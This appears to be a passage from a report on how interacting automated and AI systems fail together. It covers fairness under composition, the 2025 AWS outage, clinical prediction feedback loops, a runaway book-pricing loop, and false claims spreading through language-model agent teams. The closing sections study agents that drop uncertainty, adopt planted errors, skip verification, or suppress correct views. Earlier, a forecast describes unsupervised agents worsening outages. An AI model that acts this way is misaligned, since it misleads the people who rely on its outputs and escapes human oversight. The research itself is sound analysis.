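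Multiplying a group's chances at one stage can also offset a disadvantage. In an example from Bower and colleagues, 90 applicants from a majority and 10 from a minority compete for 20 interviews and two jobs. Tripling the minority's chances relative to the majority's, at either the interview stage or the hiring stage, raises its expected number of hires from 0.2 to 0.5. But a correction at the hiring stage is limited because the employer cannot hire more people from the minority than it interviewed, which may be only one or two.

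Dwork and Ilvento (2018), in *Fairness Under Composition*, studied a wider range of combinations. They work mainly with individual fairness, which requires that similar people have similar chances. If D(u, v) measures how much two people differ for a particular task, and p_u and p_v are their chances of a good outcome, then

|p_u − p_v| ≤ D(u, v).

In their main example, advertisers compete for one space on a web page. Anna and Beth are equally qualified for a job, and the jobs advertiser bids for each with probability 0.5. A seller of household goods bids for Anna with probability 0.6 and for Beth, who rarely buys such things, with probability 0.1. The seller wins whenever both advertisers bid, so Anna sees the job advert with probability 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2, and Beth with probability 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45. Each advertiser is fair for its own purpose, but Anna is less than half as likely as Beth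 to see the job advert.

Dwork and Ilvento prove that fair models with this problem exist for any two tasks on which people differ, whatever rule decides between competing bids. They propose picking one advertiser at random before anyone bids. If each advertiser is equally likely to be picked, Anna and Beth each have a 0.25 probability of seeing the job advert. However, this method leaves more spaces empty.

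People who apply to several lenders can face a different problem, because they need only one approval. If every lender approves one person with probability 0.1 and a slightly better candidate with probability 0.2, the gap is 0.1. With five lenders that decide independently, their chances of at least one approval are 0.41 and 0.67, a gap of 0.26. With 30 lenders the gap is only 0.04, because almost everyone gets a loan somewhere. Dwork and Ilvento also found that if the existing lenders are fair in combination and already give everyone at least an even chance of an approval, adding a fair lender that also gives everyone at least an even chance cannot make the combination unfair.

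Tests that compare groups can mislead by showing a new disparity or by missing one. Suppose everyone in one group has a 75 percent chance of approval, while half the other group has a 50 percent chance and half has 100 percent, so the averages are equal. After everyone applies twice, 93.75 percent of the first group and 87.5 percent of the second have at least one approval. A group test then shows a new disparity, even though individuals' chances have moved closer together. In another case, a jobs advertiser that reaches too few women may raise its bids for women until the totals for men and women match. If a seller of household goods still outbids it for new mothers, the extra adverts go to women without children, and the test misses the disparity. The advertiser may not be allowed to record who is a parent.

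Dwork and Ilvento conclude that testing the parts alone cannot show whether the whole system is fair or unfair, since parts that look unfair can be carefully combined into a fair system. Their theorems show what is possible but not how common it is, though the paper cites studies that observed uneven delivery in real advertising.

Dwork, Ilvento and Jagadeesan (2020) show in *Individual Fairness in Pipelines* that unfairness can be arbitrarily large with just two stages and that simple audits miss it. They consider a company that hires a team and later promotes its best performer. Suppose two equally able people have the same chance of being hired, but the company always hires one alongside a star and the other alongside beginners. The first will never be promoted and the second always will. Whoever designs the hiring stage therefore has to know something about how promotion will work, although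 the company need not settle every detail in advance. *From Models to Systems* (2024) describes a related problem in recommender systems, where the model that selects candidates may have a different objective from the model that makes the final ranking.

### Accidents in which nothing breaks

Safety researchers studied such interactions long before anyone connected AI models. The sociologist Charles Perrow developed his theory of "normal accidents" after the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) summarises his view that accidents are inevitable in systems with both interactive complexity and tight coupling. Interactive complexity means that parts can affect each other in ways that nobody planned and operators can't quickly understand, and tight coupling means that a change in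 one part rapidly affects others. Perrow concluded that people should not build such systems if an accident would be catastrophic.

Coupling is a property of the connections between components, so it can change while the components stay the same. A lender that pays out loans the next morning has overnight to notice a problem. If it starts paying within seconds, the same models form a more tightly coupled chain.

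Dulac and colleagues accept Perrow's diagnosis but consider his conclusion too pessimistic. Perrow assumed that engineers make systems safer mainly by adding backups, which add complexity and can themselves cause accidents. In 1966, a piece of metal added as an extra safety feature broke off inside the Fermi reactor in Michigan, blocked the coolant and caused part of the core to melt. But engineers can also simplify a system or loosen its connections. Air traffic control is safe largely because it divides the sky into sectors, limits what passes between them and keeps aircraft far enough apart for controllers to correct a mistake.

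Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, emphasises that accidents can happen even when no component fails. In most of the five spacecraft losses she studied, the components worked as specified, but their combined behaviour was disastrous. The Mars Polar Lander was probably lost this way. Sensors on its legs were supposed to report contact with the ground so that the software could turn off the engines, but they also tended to give a brief false signal when the legs unfolded. The software apparently treated this signal as a landing and shut down the engines 40 metres above the surface. The sensors behaved as expected and the software did what its requirements stated, so making them more reliable would not have prevented the crash.

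One can object that the failure on Mars was foreseeable, because engineers knew about the false signal but nobody had written a requirement that the software ignore it. Similarly, anyone who knew the number of applications, the referral rate and the size of the review team could have predicted the lender's 300 unreviewed files. The missing requirement there was that no referral may pass without review. Kroll and colleagues likewise argue that organisations often knew about the hazard and failed to act on it, and they reject the idea that disasters usually result from unforeseeable interactions.

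The strength of the objection depends on what "emergent" means. Darius and colleagues use the word for behaviour that nobody could deduce from the components alone, and many supposed examples would fail that test once somebody had written down all the facts. Kroll and colleagues mean only that a property is much easier to describe for the whole system than for its parts. The overload is emergent in this second sense, because it depends on volume, referral rate and staffing together, and no model's specification includes all three.

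Even when the requirement for the whole chain is fixed, the requirement for each stage also depends on how many stages there are. To keep the final pass ratio above 80 percent, two equally strict stages each need a ratio of about 89 percent. If the employer adds a third, each needs about 93 percent. A team's unchanged model can therefore meet its target one year and miss it the next because another team added a stage.

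### The Amazon outage of October 2025

Timing can also turn sensible steps into a failure. On 19 and 20 October 2025, services in a large region of Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business, failed or worked badly for more than 14 hours. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* traces the outage to the timing of automated processes. This was not an AI failure, but it shows in detail how automated processes can go wrong together.

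Many AWS services depend on a database called DynamoDB. They find it by looking up its name in a directory of addresses. A program called the Planner regularly produces new plans for this directory, and three independent copies of another program, the Enactor, apply them. Before an Enactor starts applying a plan, it checks once that the plan is newer than the one in use.

That night, one Enactor passed the check and was then unusually delayed. Meanwhile, the Planner produced many newer plans, and another Enactor applied one of them. The delayed Enactor then overwrote it with its old plan, because its check was now out of date. The faster Enactor had just started a routine clean-up of very old plans. It deleted the delayed Enactor's plan, which was now in use, and this emptied the directory entry for DynamoDB. After that, no Enactor could apply another plan, so engineers had to repair the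 directory by hand.

AWS calls this a race condition, a defect in which the result depends on the order in which processes act. In that sense the system was defective, but a test of a single Enactor could not have revealed the fault, because it occurred only when two were running.

Restoring the directory took just over two and a half hours, but the outage continued for nearly 12 more, partly because of load. The system that manages AWS's physical servers has to renew a lease on each one regularly, and many leases had expired. It had so many to renew that attempts timed out before finishing and went back into the queue. The system made no progress until engineers limited new work and restarted some of its machines. Later, new virtual machines entered service before their network settings had arrived. Automatic health checks failed on healthy equipment and removed it from use, until engineers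 switched off part of the automation.

Customers had trouble even reporting the problem. AWS had designed its support site to bypass an account database if requests to it failed. The database responded with invalid answers instead, so the bypass did not start and the site locked out legitimate users.

Engineers had to step in to fix the directory, the server leases and the health checks. In *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming*, Hochstein (2026) considers what might happen if companies let AI agents respond to outages first, with permission to act without asking anyone. He expects the agents to fix many faults, but worries that they will make a complicated one worse before a person gets involved. Engineers would then have to understand both the original problem and what the agents had done to it, perhaps while the agents were still trying to fix it. This is a forecast, and he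 offers no case in which it has happened.

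## How one system's decisions change the data another receives

Two AI systems can affect each other even if no software connects them. Suppose the lender has a collections model that predicts which borrowers will miss a payment. Staff phone the borrowers at highest risk and offer them smaller instalments, and many of them then repay in full. The lender's records show a repaid loan but not the phone call. When another team trains a new credit model on those records, the model learns that applicants like these are safe, although they repaid only because staff helped them.

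The collections model's prediction led to an action that changed the outcome. The database stored that outcome, and the credit model then learned from it. A diagram of the lender's software would show no arrow from one model to the other. If the second system is a later version of the first, or if its decisions affect the first in turn, the path forms a feedback loop.

Researchers use the term performative prediction for predictions that change what they predict. Such a prediction can make itself false, as in the collections example, or true. In an example from *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a lender charges an applicant a higher interest rate because a model predicts a default, and the higher payments cause the default.

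### The 23-million-dollar book about flies

The simplest loops involve systems that do not learn. In 2011 the biologist Michael Eisen found two new copies of *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print textbook, on sale at Amazon for more than a million dollars each, while used copies started at $35.54. Eisen (2011) worked out in *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies* that two sellers were setting their prices automatically. Once a day, profnath set its price at 0.9983 times bordeebook's. Some hours later, bordeebook set its own at 1.270589 times profnath's new price.

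Each rule makes some sense on its own. The first seller, profnath, wanted to undercut the competition slightly. Eisen guessed that the second, bordeebook, did not own the book and planned to buy profnath's copy if anyone placed an order, so it needed a price well above profnath's. But together the rules multiplied both prices by 0.9983 × 1.270589, or about 1.268, in every round. When Eisen first looked, profnath was asking $1,730,045.91. A day later both prices were close to $2.8 million, and by that evening bordeebook's had reached $3.5 million.

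After k rounds, the price is

starting price × (m₁ × m₂)ᵏ,

where m₁ and m₂ are the two multipliers. The price grows if their product is above 1, stays the same if it is exactly 1 and shrinks if it is below 1. With more sellers, all of their multipliers go into the product. If profnath had undercut its rival by 25 percent, the product would have been 0.95 and both prices would have fallen by about 5 percent a day.

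The price peaked at 23,698,655.93 dollars on 18 April. The next day profnath cut its price to 106.23 dollars, and bordeebook's rule produced a price of 134.97 dollars. Growing at 27 percent a day, that price would return to the peak in about 51 days. Neither rule included an upper limit or changed during the climb.

The same condition applies to small errors in other loops. Each round multiplies an error by the sensitivities of all the stages, so the error grows if their product is larger than 1. Suppose the lender's credit model overestimates a group's default risk by one percentage point. The lender charges the group more, which raises its actual default rate by 0.3 points, and the next version of the model learns from those defaults. The error shrinks to 0.3 points, then to 0.09, and soon becomes negligible. If each point of error caused more than one point of extra defaults, the error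 would keep growing until something else limited it. When a warning prevents the harm it predicts, the product is negative, so an estimate that is too high in one round tends to be too low in the next.

### Why a successful model can look inaccurate

Hospitals offer clear examples of predictions that affect their own outcomes. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes an imaginary model that decides who may receive ECMO, a treatment in which a machine adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. Doctors offer ECMO only to patients with at least a 10 percent chance of survival. The model gives a certain kind of transplant patient a 9 percent chance, so these patients do not get the treatment and die. After retraining on their records, the model gives the next such patient a zero percent chance. Because the hospital no longer treats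 these patients with ECMO, it cannot learn from its own records whether the treatment has improved enough to save them.

A model whose warnings save people has the opposite problem. In an invented example, 100 of the 1,000 patients on a ward would develop sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, if nobody acted on the model's warnings. The model flags 160 patients, including 80 of those 100, and treatment prevents sepsis in half of those 80.

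| | Nobody acts on the warnings | Treatment prevents 40 cases |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, develops sepsis | 80 | 40 |
| Flagged, stays well | 80 | 120 |
| Not flagged, develops sepsis | 20 | 20 |
| Not flagged, stays well | 820 | 820 |
| Share of warnings that prove right | 50% | 25% |
| Sensitivity (share of sepsis cases flagged) | 80% | 67% |
| Specificity (share of well patients not flagged) | 91% | 87% |

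The model flagged the same people in both columns. Its measured performance is worse in the second because the 40 patients it helped to save count as false alarms. If treatment had prevented all 80 cases, every warning would have counted as a false alarm.

This loss is an artefact of measurement, and it can be large. Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, simulated a model whose true performance stayed constant while its warnings led doctors to treat more patients. When the share of patients treated rose by 16 percentage points, measured sensitivity was about 40 percent too low, and the measured share of warnings that proved right was about 65 percent too low. The share of unflagged patients who stay well (820 of 840 in the example) was still measured accurately, as it is whenever a model affects treatment only through its warnings.

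A hospital that mistakes the artefact for a real decline may abandon a model that is saving lives, or retrain it. Retraining can make the decline real. On the invented ward, half of the flagged patients would develop sepsis without treatment, but the records show that only a quarter did. A model trained on those records would estimate these patients' risk at 25 percent. If doctors treat only patients with an estimated risk above 40 percent, they will stop treating this group, and half of them will develop sepsis. The next retraining would restore the warning, and the one after that would remove it again.

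The figure of 25 percent is the risk on a ward where doctors still respond to the old warnings, but the doctor needs to know the risk if nobody responds. Chislett, Aslett and colleagues (2024) point out in *Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management* that the same thing could happen with QRISK3, which estimates the risk of cardiovascular disease over ten years. A high score can lead a doctor to prescribe statins. If the statins work and somebody retrains the model on the results, it will underestimate the risk of similar patients who have not yet received them.

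### The simulation with 130,000 admissions

*Real-world usage diminishes validity of Artificial Intelligence tools* (Vaid, Sawant and colleagues, 2022) gives the most detailed estimate of such damage. *Annals of Internal Medicine* published the study in 2023 under another title. The researchers used records of about 130,000 critical-care admissions at the Mount Sinai hospitals in New York and Beth Israel Deaconess in Boston. They trained models to predict death and acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function, from measurements taken over 12 hours. They then edited the recorded outcomes as if doctors had used the models. For example, if a model correctly predicted a death and the simulated treatment prevented it, they changed the record from death to survival.

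Nobody knew how often doctors would act on the warnings or how often treatment would work, so Vaid and colleagues tried a range of assumptions. In the first two scenarios, they varied the share of correct warnings that led doctors to prevent the outcome, from 0 to 75 percent. In the third, they varied how often doctors acted on warnings, whether or not it helped. They set the models' thresholds to catch 90 percent of the patients who had the outcome, so a worse model would mainly give more false alarms (lower specificity).

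| Scenario | Model tested | Assumption | Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining once | Death | 5% of correct warnings prevent a death | Specificity | 44% | 27% |
| Repeated retraining, average | Death | 5% | Specificity | 60% | 48% |
| Repeated retraining, average | Death | 50% | Specificity | 60% | 41% |
| New model after another | Death | 5% of correct kidney warnings prevent the injury | Specificity | 63% | 58% |
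| New model after another | Death | 50% | Specificity | 63% | 54% |
| Two models at once | Kidney injury | Doctors act on 75% of correct warnings | Effective accuracy | 45% | 33% |
| Two models at once | Death | 75% | Effective accuracy | 49% | 35% |

The percentages in news reports are relative losses. ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* reports that specificity fell by 9 to 39 percent after one retraining and by 8 to 15 percent when a new model followed another, and that effective accuracy fell by 1 to 28 percent when two models were used at once. The 39 percent is the fall in specificity from 44 to 27 percent in the table. With that fall, the share of surviving patients who would trigger a false alarm rises from 56 to 73 percent.

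In the first scenario, Vaid and colleagues divided the Boston records into ten periods. They trained a model on one period, simulated its use in the next, retrained it on the altered records and repeated this through the last period. Most of the damage came in the first two or three rounds. The retrained models also tended to underestimate risk, as happened on the invented ward.

The damage is surprisingly large when the model prevents only 5 percent of the deaths it predicts, and it grows surprisingly little when that rate rises to 50 percent. This may be partly because Vaid and colleagues also assumed that staff would neglect some patients the model had cleared, and that 1 percent of those it had rightly cleared would die as a result. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients die, and the model catches 90 of them and rightly clears 400 of the survivors. Preventing 5 percent of the predicted deaths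 then saves four or five people, while four others die of neglect. The patients who die of neglect had looked healthy, so a model that must still catch 90 percent of deaths has to flag many more people who look healthy. According to the preprint, retraining does harm even with little or no neglect, but its main figures include neglect.

Some of the measured loss may also be an artefact of the evaluation. Vaid and colleagues tested the retrained models on records that still contained the altered outcomes, so a model's warning about a patient whom an earlier version had helped to save could be counted as an error.

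The second scenario most resembles two unconnected systems. The Mount Sinai hospitals first use a model that predicts kidney injury, and later somebody trains a model that predicts death. Of the 1,074 deaths in the training records, 404 followed a kidney injury within 72 hours, so preventing the injury might also have prevented the death. The simulation changed 18 deaths to survivals at the 5 percent rate and 185 at the 50 percent rate. Specificity fell by five points with only 18 records changed, which is a large drop, and chance may account for some of it. The new models tended to overestimate risk, the opposite of the error in the first scenario, so a hospital could not correct for both with one fixed adjustment.

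In the third scenario, the two models run side by side. When doctors act on one model's warning, the patient's condition changes, and the other model's prediction describes a state that no longer exists. The simulation counted every such prediction as invalid. The total rose from 259 when doctors acted on 10 percent of the warnings to 12,803 when they acted on 75 percent. These numbers are probably too high, since a prediction can still be right after a small change in treatment. Running all the models again whenever treatment changes would fix the problem, but it may require new blood tests each time.

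### What hospitals have observed

Most of the evidence about how much one medical model harms another still comes from simulations. Vaid says in Mount Sinai's *What Is the Impact of Predictive AI in the Health Care Setting?* that the findings apply equally outside health care. It is plausible that the same mechanism operates elsewhere, but the study tested only intensive care, and the size of any effect in other settings depends on how often people act on predictions and how effective those actions are.

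Some real data fit the theory. In *The early warning paradox*, Logan Ellis, Palmer and colleagues (2025) used records from King's College Hospital in London to test how well haemoglobin and age each predicted death within 24 hours. Haemoglobin did no better than chance, although a low level can be a sign of severe bleeding. Age did far better. Their explanation is that doctors can treat bleeding but not age, so patients with low haemoglobin often survive. A model trained on such records may learn to identify patients who will die regardless of treatment and miss those whom doctors could save. The comparison doesn't prove that treatment made haemoglobin look useless, because haemoglobin might have been a weak predictor over 24 hours even without treatment.

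Other results suggest that the simulation's assumptions may be too optimistic. In two randomised trials described by Logan Ellis and colleagues, computer alerts for kidney injury changed what doctors did, but neither trial found that patients benefited. In one of them, patients at non-teaching hospitals were more likely to die with the alerts (15.6 percent) than without (8.6 percent). Alerts that do not prevent deaths cannot turn deaths into survivals in the records, but if they do harm, they can still contaminate the records by turning survivals into deaths. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* reports better results for a sepsis system called TREWS, with fewer deaths in a prospective study at several hospitals. That success would make the later records more misleading for anyone who trains another sepsis model on them.

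The same article describes an observed case in which human decisions affected a model's inputs. The Epic Sepsis Model, which many American hospitals have used, reportedly identified high-risk patients in 87 percent of cases. That figure fell to 63 percent when the test used only data from before doctors suspected sepsis, and to 53 percent when it used only data from before they ordered a blood culture. The model had partly learned to detect the doctors' own suspicion from traces in the record, such as test orders, so their earlier decisions made it look better than it was.

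Observing a model after release rarely shows why its accuracy fell. *Prospective validation and real-time implementation* reports a modest fall in accuracy for a model that predicts death after surgery, after a hospital connected it to live records. The fall could have come from doctors acting on the model's output in some cases, or from differences between the new patients and those in the original data. Many hospitals would not notice a decline. According to *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025), clinicians often check performance manually and only occasionally, and Okunola, in *Strategies for Embedding Prediction Models in Clinical Decision‑Making Workflows*, notes that many health systems lack the staff and equipment to check it routinely. The Amazon loop was much easier to establish because both prices were public and both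 rules stayed fixed.

Retraining can also help. *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction* tested a model that predicts which emergency patients will need a bed, using records from 2018 to 2023. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the original model averaged 0.875, and versions retrained every six months averaged 0.893. The models ran on past records, so their predictions had not influenced anyone's treatment. The result supports retraining on records that the model has not affected, and doesn't contradict Vaid and colleagues.

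### Remedies and their ethical cost

A hospital can start by recording which predictions staff saw and which they acted on. Without this record, nobody can later tell a patient saved by treatment from a false alarm. Vaid and colleagues strongly recommend keeping it, and they tested two obvious ways of using it to repair the damage. One gave the model an extra input that marked the patients doctors had acted on, and the other removed those patients from the training data. Both helped in some cases, but neither restored the lost specificity in the first scenario or made a noticeable difference at high rates of effective treatment in the second.

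Adding treatment as an input can make predictions worse. Doctors tend to treat the sickest patients, so a model may learn to associate treatment with danger and raise its risk estimate for the people whom treatment has made safer. Using only untreated patients as a comparison group fails for a similar reason. *Holdouts set for safe predictive model updating* (2022) warns that people who received a score but no treatment are not a fair sample. A doctor may have seen that they were healthier than the score suggested, or too ill to benefit.

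Ansari and colleagues instead correct the measurements afterwards. For the share of warnings that are right, their formula is

true share = P(D | A) − CE / P(A),

where P(D | A) is the recorded share of flagged patients who fall ill, P(A) is the share of patients flagged, and CE is the model's effect on the overall rate of illness. On the invented ward, the model prevented 40 cases among 1,000 patients, so CE is −0.04. The true share is 0.25 + 0.04/0.16 = 0.50, which is the figure in the first column of the table. But a real hospital doesn't know that treatment prevented 40 cases. It has to estimate this from how well the treatment works, and the estimate will be wrong if treated and untreated patients differ in ways that the records do not show. In simulations the corrected figures closely followed the true ones. Ansari and colleagues have not yet tested the method on a hospital's real outcomes,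 and it works only for yes-or-no outcomes with one prediction per patient or stay.

The most reliable remedy is a hold-out set, a randomly chosen group of patients for whom doctors receive no score. These patients are eligible for the same treatments as others. Their records show what happens without the model, so the hospital can use them to retrain it and to measure whether using it helps patients.

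The patients whose scores are withheld bear the risk. In an invented example, a health service has a model that predicts emergency admissions for 100,000 patients, and it withholds the scores of 5,000. If acting on scores prevents four admissions per 1,000 patients, this group will have about 20 avoidable admissions. If the cleaner data then improve the model enough to prevent one more admission per 1,000 among the other 95,000, the service prevents 95 more. Many people would accept that exchange, but if the outcome were death from sepsis, it would mean about 20 avoidable deaths among patients who had not agreed to the risk.

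Chislett and colleagues make a similar distinction. They think a hold-out set could be justified for SPARRA, a Scottish model that predicts emergency admissions over the next year, because the danger is not immediate and a family doctor considers much besides the score. They think using one for the Epic Sepsis Model would be a gross violation of research ethics, with or without consent, because the patients are already in hospital and could die if a warning is missed. Clean data are most needed in cases like this, where collecting them is hardest to justify, because an inaccurate model does the most harm there.

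Asking for volunteers respects patients' choices, but volunteers differ from other patients, so a model trained on their data may be less accurate for groups that seldom volunteer. Withholding scores from whole hospitals or districts, chosen at random, gives neighbours the same care, although it makes the quality of care depend on where people live. Balcarcel and colleagues favour such trials where they are practical, but note that a trial can take years, by which time the model may be out of date.

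A lender has an even bigger gap in its records, because applicants it declines never get the chance to repay. It could fill the gap by approving a small random sample of the people its model would turn down. Some of those loans would go bad, costing the lender money and leaving some borrowers with debts they could not pay.

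## Error spread among language-model agents

Agents built on language models mostly send each other ordinary text. One sentence can contain a fact, a guess and an instruction, and the format does not show which is which. A loan file, by contrast, has fixed fields, so a wrong income stays in the box marked "income".

Suppose the lender replaces its models with four agents that write to each other. The first agent reads an applicant's file and writes, "The employer has not replied, but the contract is probably permanent." The second shortens this to "The applicant has a permanent contract," which leaves out the doubt and the reason for it. The third rates the default risk as low because the job is secure, and the fourth recommends a larger loan because the risk is low. The recommendation depends on the contract being permanent but doesn't mention it, so a person who reads only the recommendation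 has no reason to phone the employer.

A document model that passes on only a label similarly omits how uncertain the label is, but a developer can fix that by adding a probability field. When agents exchange free text, each one that rewrites a message can leave out the uncertainty, even if earlier agents kept it.

This makes errors hard to trace. Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, count an agent as having adopted a false claim if its output states or implies the claim, or if its conclusion would fail without it. The lender's fourth agent meets only the second condition, so a search for "permanent contract" would miss it. They also count a claim as an error if the material the agent received doesn't support it. The second agent therefore made an error when it dropped "probably", even if the contract later turns out to be permanent.

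*Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a real case in which agents working in sequence settled on a confident probability, although none of the later agents had checked whether the earlier ones had found any substantial evidence. In another case, the agents criticised each other's work, and the pressure to agree suppressed a correct minority view. These are single cases and do not show how often either problem occurs.

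### A model of how a claim spreads

Xie and colleagues describe the spread of a false claim with mathematics similar to that of epidemics. Let s_i(t) be the probability that agent i has adopted the claim at round t. The correction rate δ is the probability that an agent drops the claim again in one round. The transmission probability β is the chance that a message from an agent that has adopted the claim leads a reader to adopt it. The connection matrix A records who reads whom, with a_ij = 1 if agent i reads agent j's output and 0 if not. Then

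s_i(t+1) = (1 − δ)s_i(t) + (1 − s_i(t)) × f_i(t),

where

f_i(t) = 1 − ∏_j (1 − β a_ij s_j(t)).

The first equation has the same form as the one for a chain whose stages correct some errors and add others, but f_i replaces the constant new-error rate and rises as more of the agents that i reads adopt the claim. If β is 0.37, an agent that receives the claim from one source adopts it with probability 0.37. With four sources, the probability is 1 − 0.63⁴, or about 0.84. Repetition can therefore spread a claim widely even when each message is fairly unconvincing.

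The product in f_i assumes that each message has an independent chance of success. This is doubtful for agents built on the same model, whose errors are often correlated. Repetition adds little if an agent that rejects a claim once rejects it every time, but it adds more than the formula predicts if the agent takes four repetitions as independent confirmation.

While few agents have adopted the claim, the equations are nearly linear:

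s(t+1) ≈ [(1 − δ)I + βA] s(t),

where I is the identity matrix. After some rounds, adoption in this simplified system changes by a factor of about (1 − δ) + βρ(A) per round. The term ρ(A) is the spectral radius of A, the largest absolute value among its eigenvalues. The claim keeps spreading if the factor is above 1, which means

βρ(A) > δ.

The spectral radius, ρ(A), measures how much the connections multiply a circulating message per round. If five agents all read each other, every message has four readers and ρ(A) is 4. In a star network, four workers exchange messages with a central agent but not with each other. A message from the centre reaches four workers in one round, and all four can repeat it to the centre in the next. The message is multiplied by 4 over two rounds, or 2 per round, so ρ(A) is 2.

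### Why the criterion misses a one-way chain

In a chain where each agent reads only the previous agent's output, messages never return to an earlier agent, so ρ(A) is zero. This makes βρ(A) zero as well, so the criterion predicts no growth even if every agent copies every error it receives.

Xie and colleagues nevertheless found that a false signal spread very well along such a chain. They connected five agents in four arrangements, gave one agent a random codeword, and recorded which agents' outputs contained it over five rounds. They ran each arrangement 20 times and fitted β and δ to the average curve. For the chain, their appendix lists only links from each agent to the next. The spectral radii in the table follow from the links in the appendix.

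| Arrangement | β | δ | ρ(A) | βρ(A) | Agents with the codeword at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Star | 0.67 | 0 | 2 | 1.34 | 100% |
| One-way chain | 0.92 | 0.005 | 0 | 0 | 92% |
| Chain with possible backward links | 0.85 | 0.02 | 0 to 1.7 | 0 to 1.5 | 82% |
| All agents read each other | 0.37 | 0.025 | 4 | 1.48 | 98% |

In the third arrangement, each pair of neighbours had a 30 percent chance of an added backward link, drawn once before the experiment. Any such link raises the spectral radius from 0 to at least 1. By the criterion, this chain should be at least as dangerous as the one-way chain, but the codeword reached fewer agents in it.

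The mathematics is correct, but it shows only whether an error will keep multiplying as messages circulate, and an error can do all its damage in a single pass. If each agent in the one-way chain had only one chance to adopt the codeword, the fifth would still do so with probability 0.92⁴, or 72 percent. A supervisor that sends one message to 100 workers and reads nothing back has a spectral radius of zero, but at the same β it would mislead about 92 of them. A lender with a one-way chain mainly needs to know whether an error will reach the last agent, and multiplying the probabilities along the route is a better way to estimate that.

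The criterion can also be met when an error spreads little. When Xie and colleagues added a filter that screened messages, βρ(A) still exceeded δ by 0.07 to 0.15 in all four settings for which they report the difference. But only 4 to 18 percent of agents had adopted the error by the end of the run. At a growth rate of 7 to 15 percent per round, an error that starts small stays small over a handful of rounds. The risk would be greater for a team that works for hundreds of rounds. Xie and colleagues call the criterion a heuristic, not a calibrated predictor of risk.

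The model's close fit to the codeword data is only weak evidence about how false beliefs spread. A codeword has no meaning, so an agent has no grounds for correcting it, which may be why the fitted δ is almost zero. With δ this low, nearly any loop satisfies the criterion. The fit also started every agent at the average level seen in the first round, so it is more a test of the overall curve than of the route from agent to agent. The model's typical error was 3 to 7 percentage points for the codeword, but about 17 points when Xie and colleagues fitted it to logs in which the agents passed on meaningful false claims.

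### Planted errors in six frameworks

Xie and colleagues also planted a meaningful error in teams built with six common frameworks, software kits for connecting agents. Each team had three or four agents with roles such as architect, engineer and reviewer. In LangChain and MetaGPT, agents only passed work forwards. LangGraph and CrewAI used a central agent, and AutoGen and CAMEL put all agents in a shared conversation.

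The researchers added a plausible but outdated notice about a change of data source to the first agent's instructions. In five of the six frameworks, every agent adopted it in every run. In LangChain, the sixth, an average of 89 percent of agents did. Reviewers in some teams did not reliably stop the error. MetaGPT, one of the five, has no backward links, so this is another case where an error spread fully even though the growth criterion would have predicted no spread.

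The first agent unsurprisingly accepted the notice, since agents are supposed to follow their instructions. The experiment mainly shows that later agents accepted the first agent's output. It can't show how often such errors arise, because the researchers introduced this one themselves.

A false claim spread much less when it arrived as a plain statement in a message. Xie and colleagues inserted such a claim into teams of agents working on data analysis, mathematics and general science questions, with 60 runs for each combination of framework and task. In most combinations, the claim affected the final product in 0 to 12 percent of runs. The exception was MetaGPT on mathematics, at 46.7 percent.

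Agents may trust their instructions more than other text, which would explain part of the difference. But the measures also differed, because the first experiment counted agents that had adopted the error and the second counted final products that contained it. The low figures for messages don't show that the agents checked the claim against evidence, because claims the researchers disguised as legitimate got through in up to 100 percent of runs.

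For a lender, an outdated line in a shared instruction file could be more dangerous than the same line in an applicant's letter. It may also be harder to notice, since people investigating a bad decision are likely to look at the letter first.

### Where an error starts and when someone corrects it

In the two frameworks with a central agent, LangGraph and CrewAI, how far an error spread depended heavily on where it started. An error planted in the central agent had a 100 percent infection rate in both. An error planted in an outer agent had a rate of 9.7 percent in LangGraph and 15.9 percent in CrewAI. The outer agents cannot read each other's work directly, so an error in one of them has to pass through the central agent, which can drop it.

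The same arrangement can therefore keep most errors from spreading far and still fail completely when an error starts with the central agent. Suppose a team has one central agent and nine workers, each equally likely to introduce an error. LangGraph's infection rates were 100 percent for errors starting with the central agent and 9.7 percent for those starting with a worker, so the average would be 0.1 × 100 + 0.9 × 9.7, or about 19 percent. The central agent accounts for more than half of that average. This assumes the measured rates would hold in a larger team, which nobody has tested.

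Xie and colleagues argue that errors also become harder to reverse as the agents build on them. An early mistake about a data source can determine the code, the tests and the report, which then all agree with each other, so a correction has to change all of them. This is plausible, but their measurement supports it only weakly. When they intervened at step 2, the agents had accumulated 1.0 contaminated rounds on average, compared with 2.9 at step 4 and 3.9 at step 6. That count would rise with the delay even if late corrections worked as well as early ones. A better test would compare how often corrections at each step succeeded.

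### Failures that nobody planted

Ordinary failures look more varied. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Mert Cemri, Melissa Pan and colleagues, 2025) classifies them. The paper's first version covered 150 tasks in five frameworks, and expert annotators identified 14 kinds of failure, according to *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025). The collection later grew to 1,642 logs from seven frameworks. According to *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026), a language model labelled these logs.

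*Superficial Success vs. Internal Breakdown* (2026) summarises the three groups that the 14 kinds of failure fall into. System design issues include agents that depart from their task or role, and teams that have no rule for when to stop. Inter-agent misalignment includes agents that drift off the task or ignore what another agent told them. Task verification covers checks that are missing, incomplete or wrong.

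One bad loan handled by the lender's four agents could involve all three types of failure. If nobody had told the second agent to keep expressions of doubt, that would be a design issue. If the third agent had received a warning about the employer and ignored it, that would be misalignment. If the fourth had approved the file without opening the source documents, that would be a verification failure. Counts of failure types therefore do not necessarily identify a single cause.

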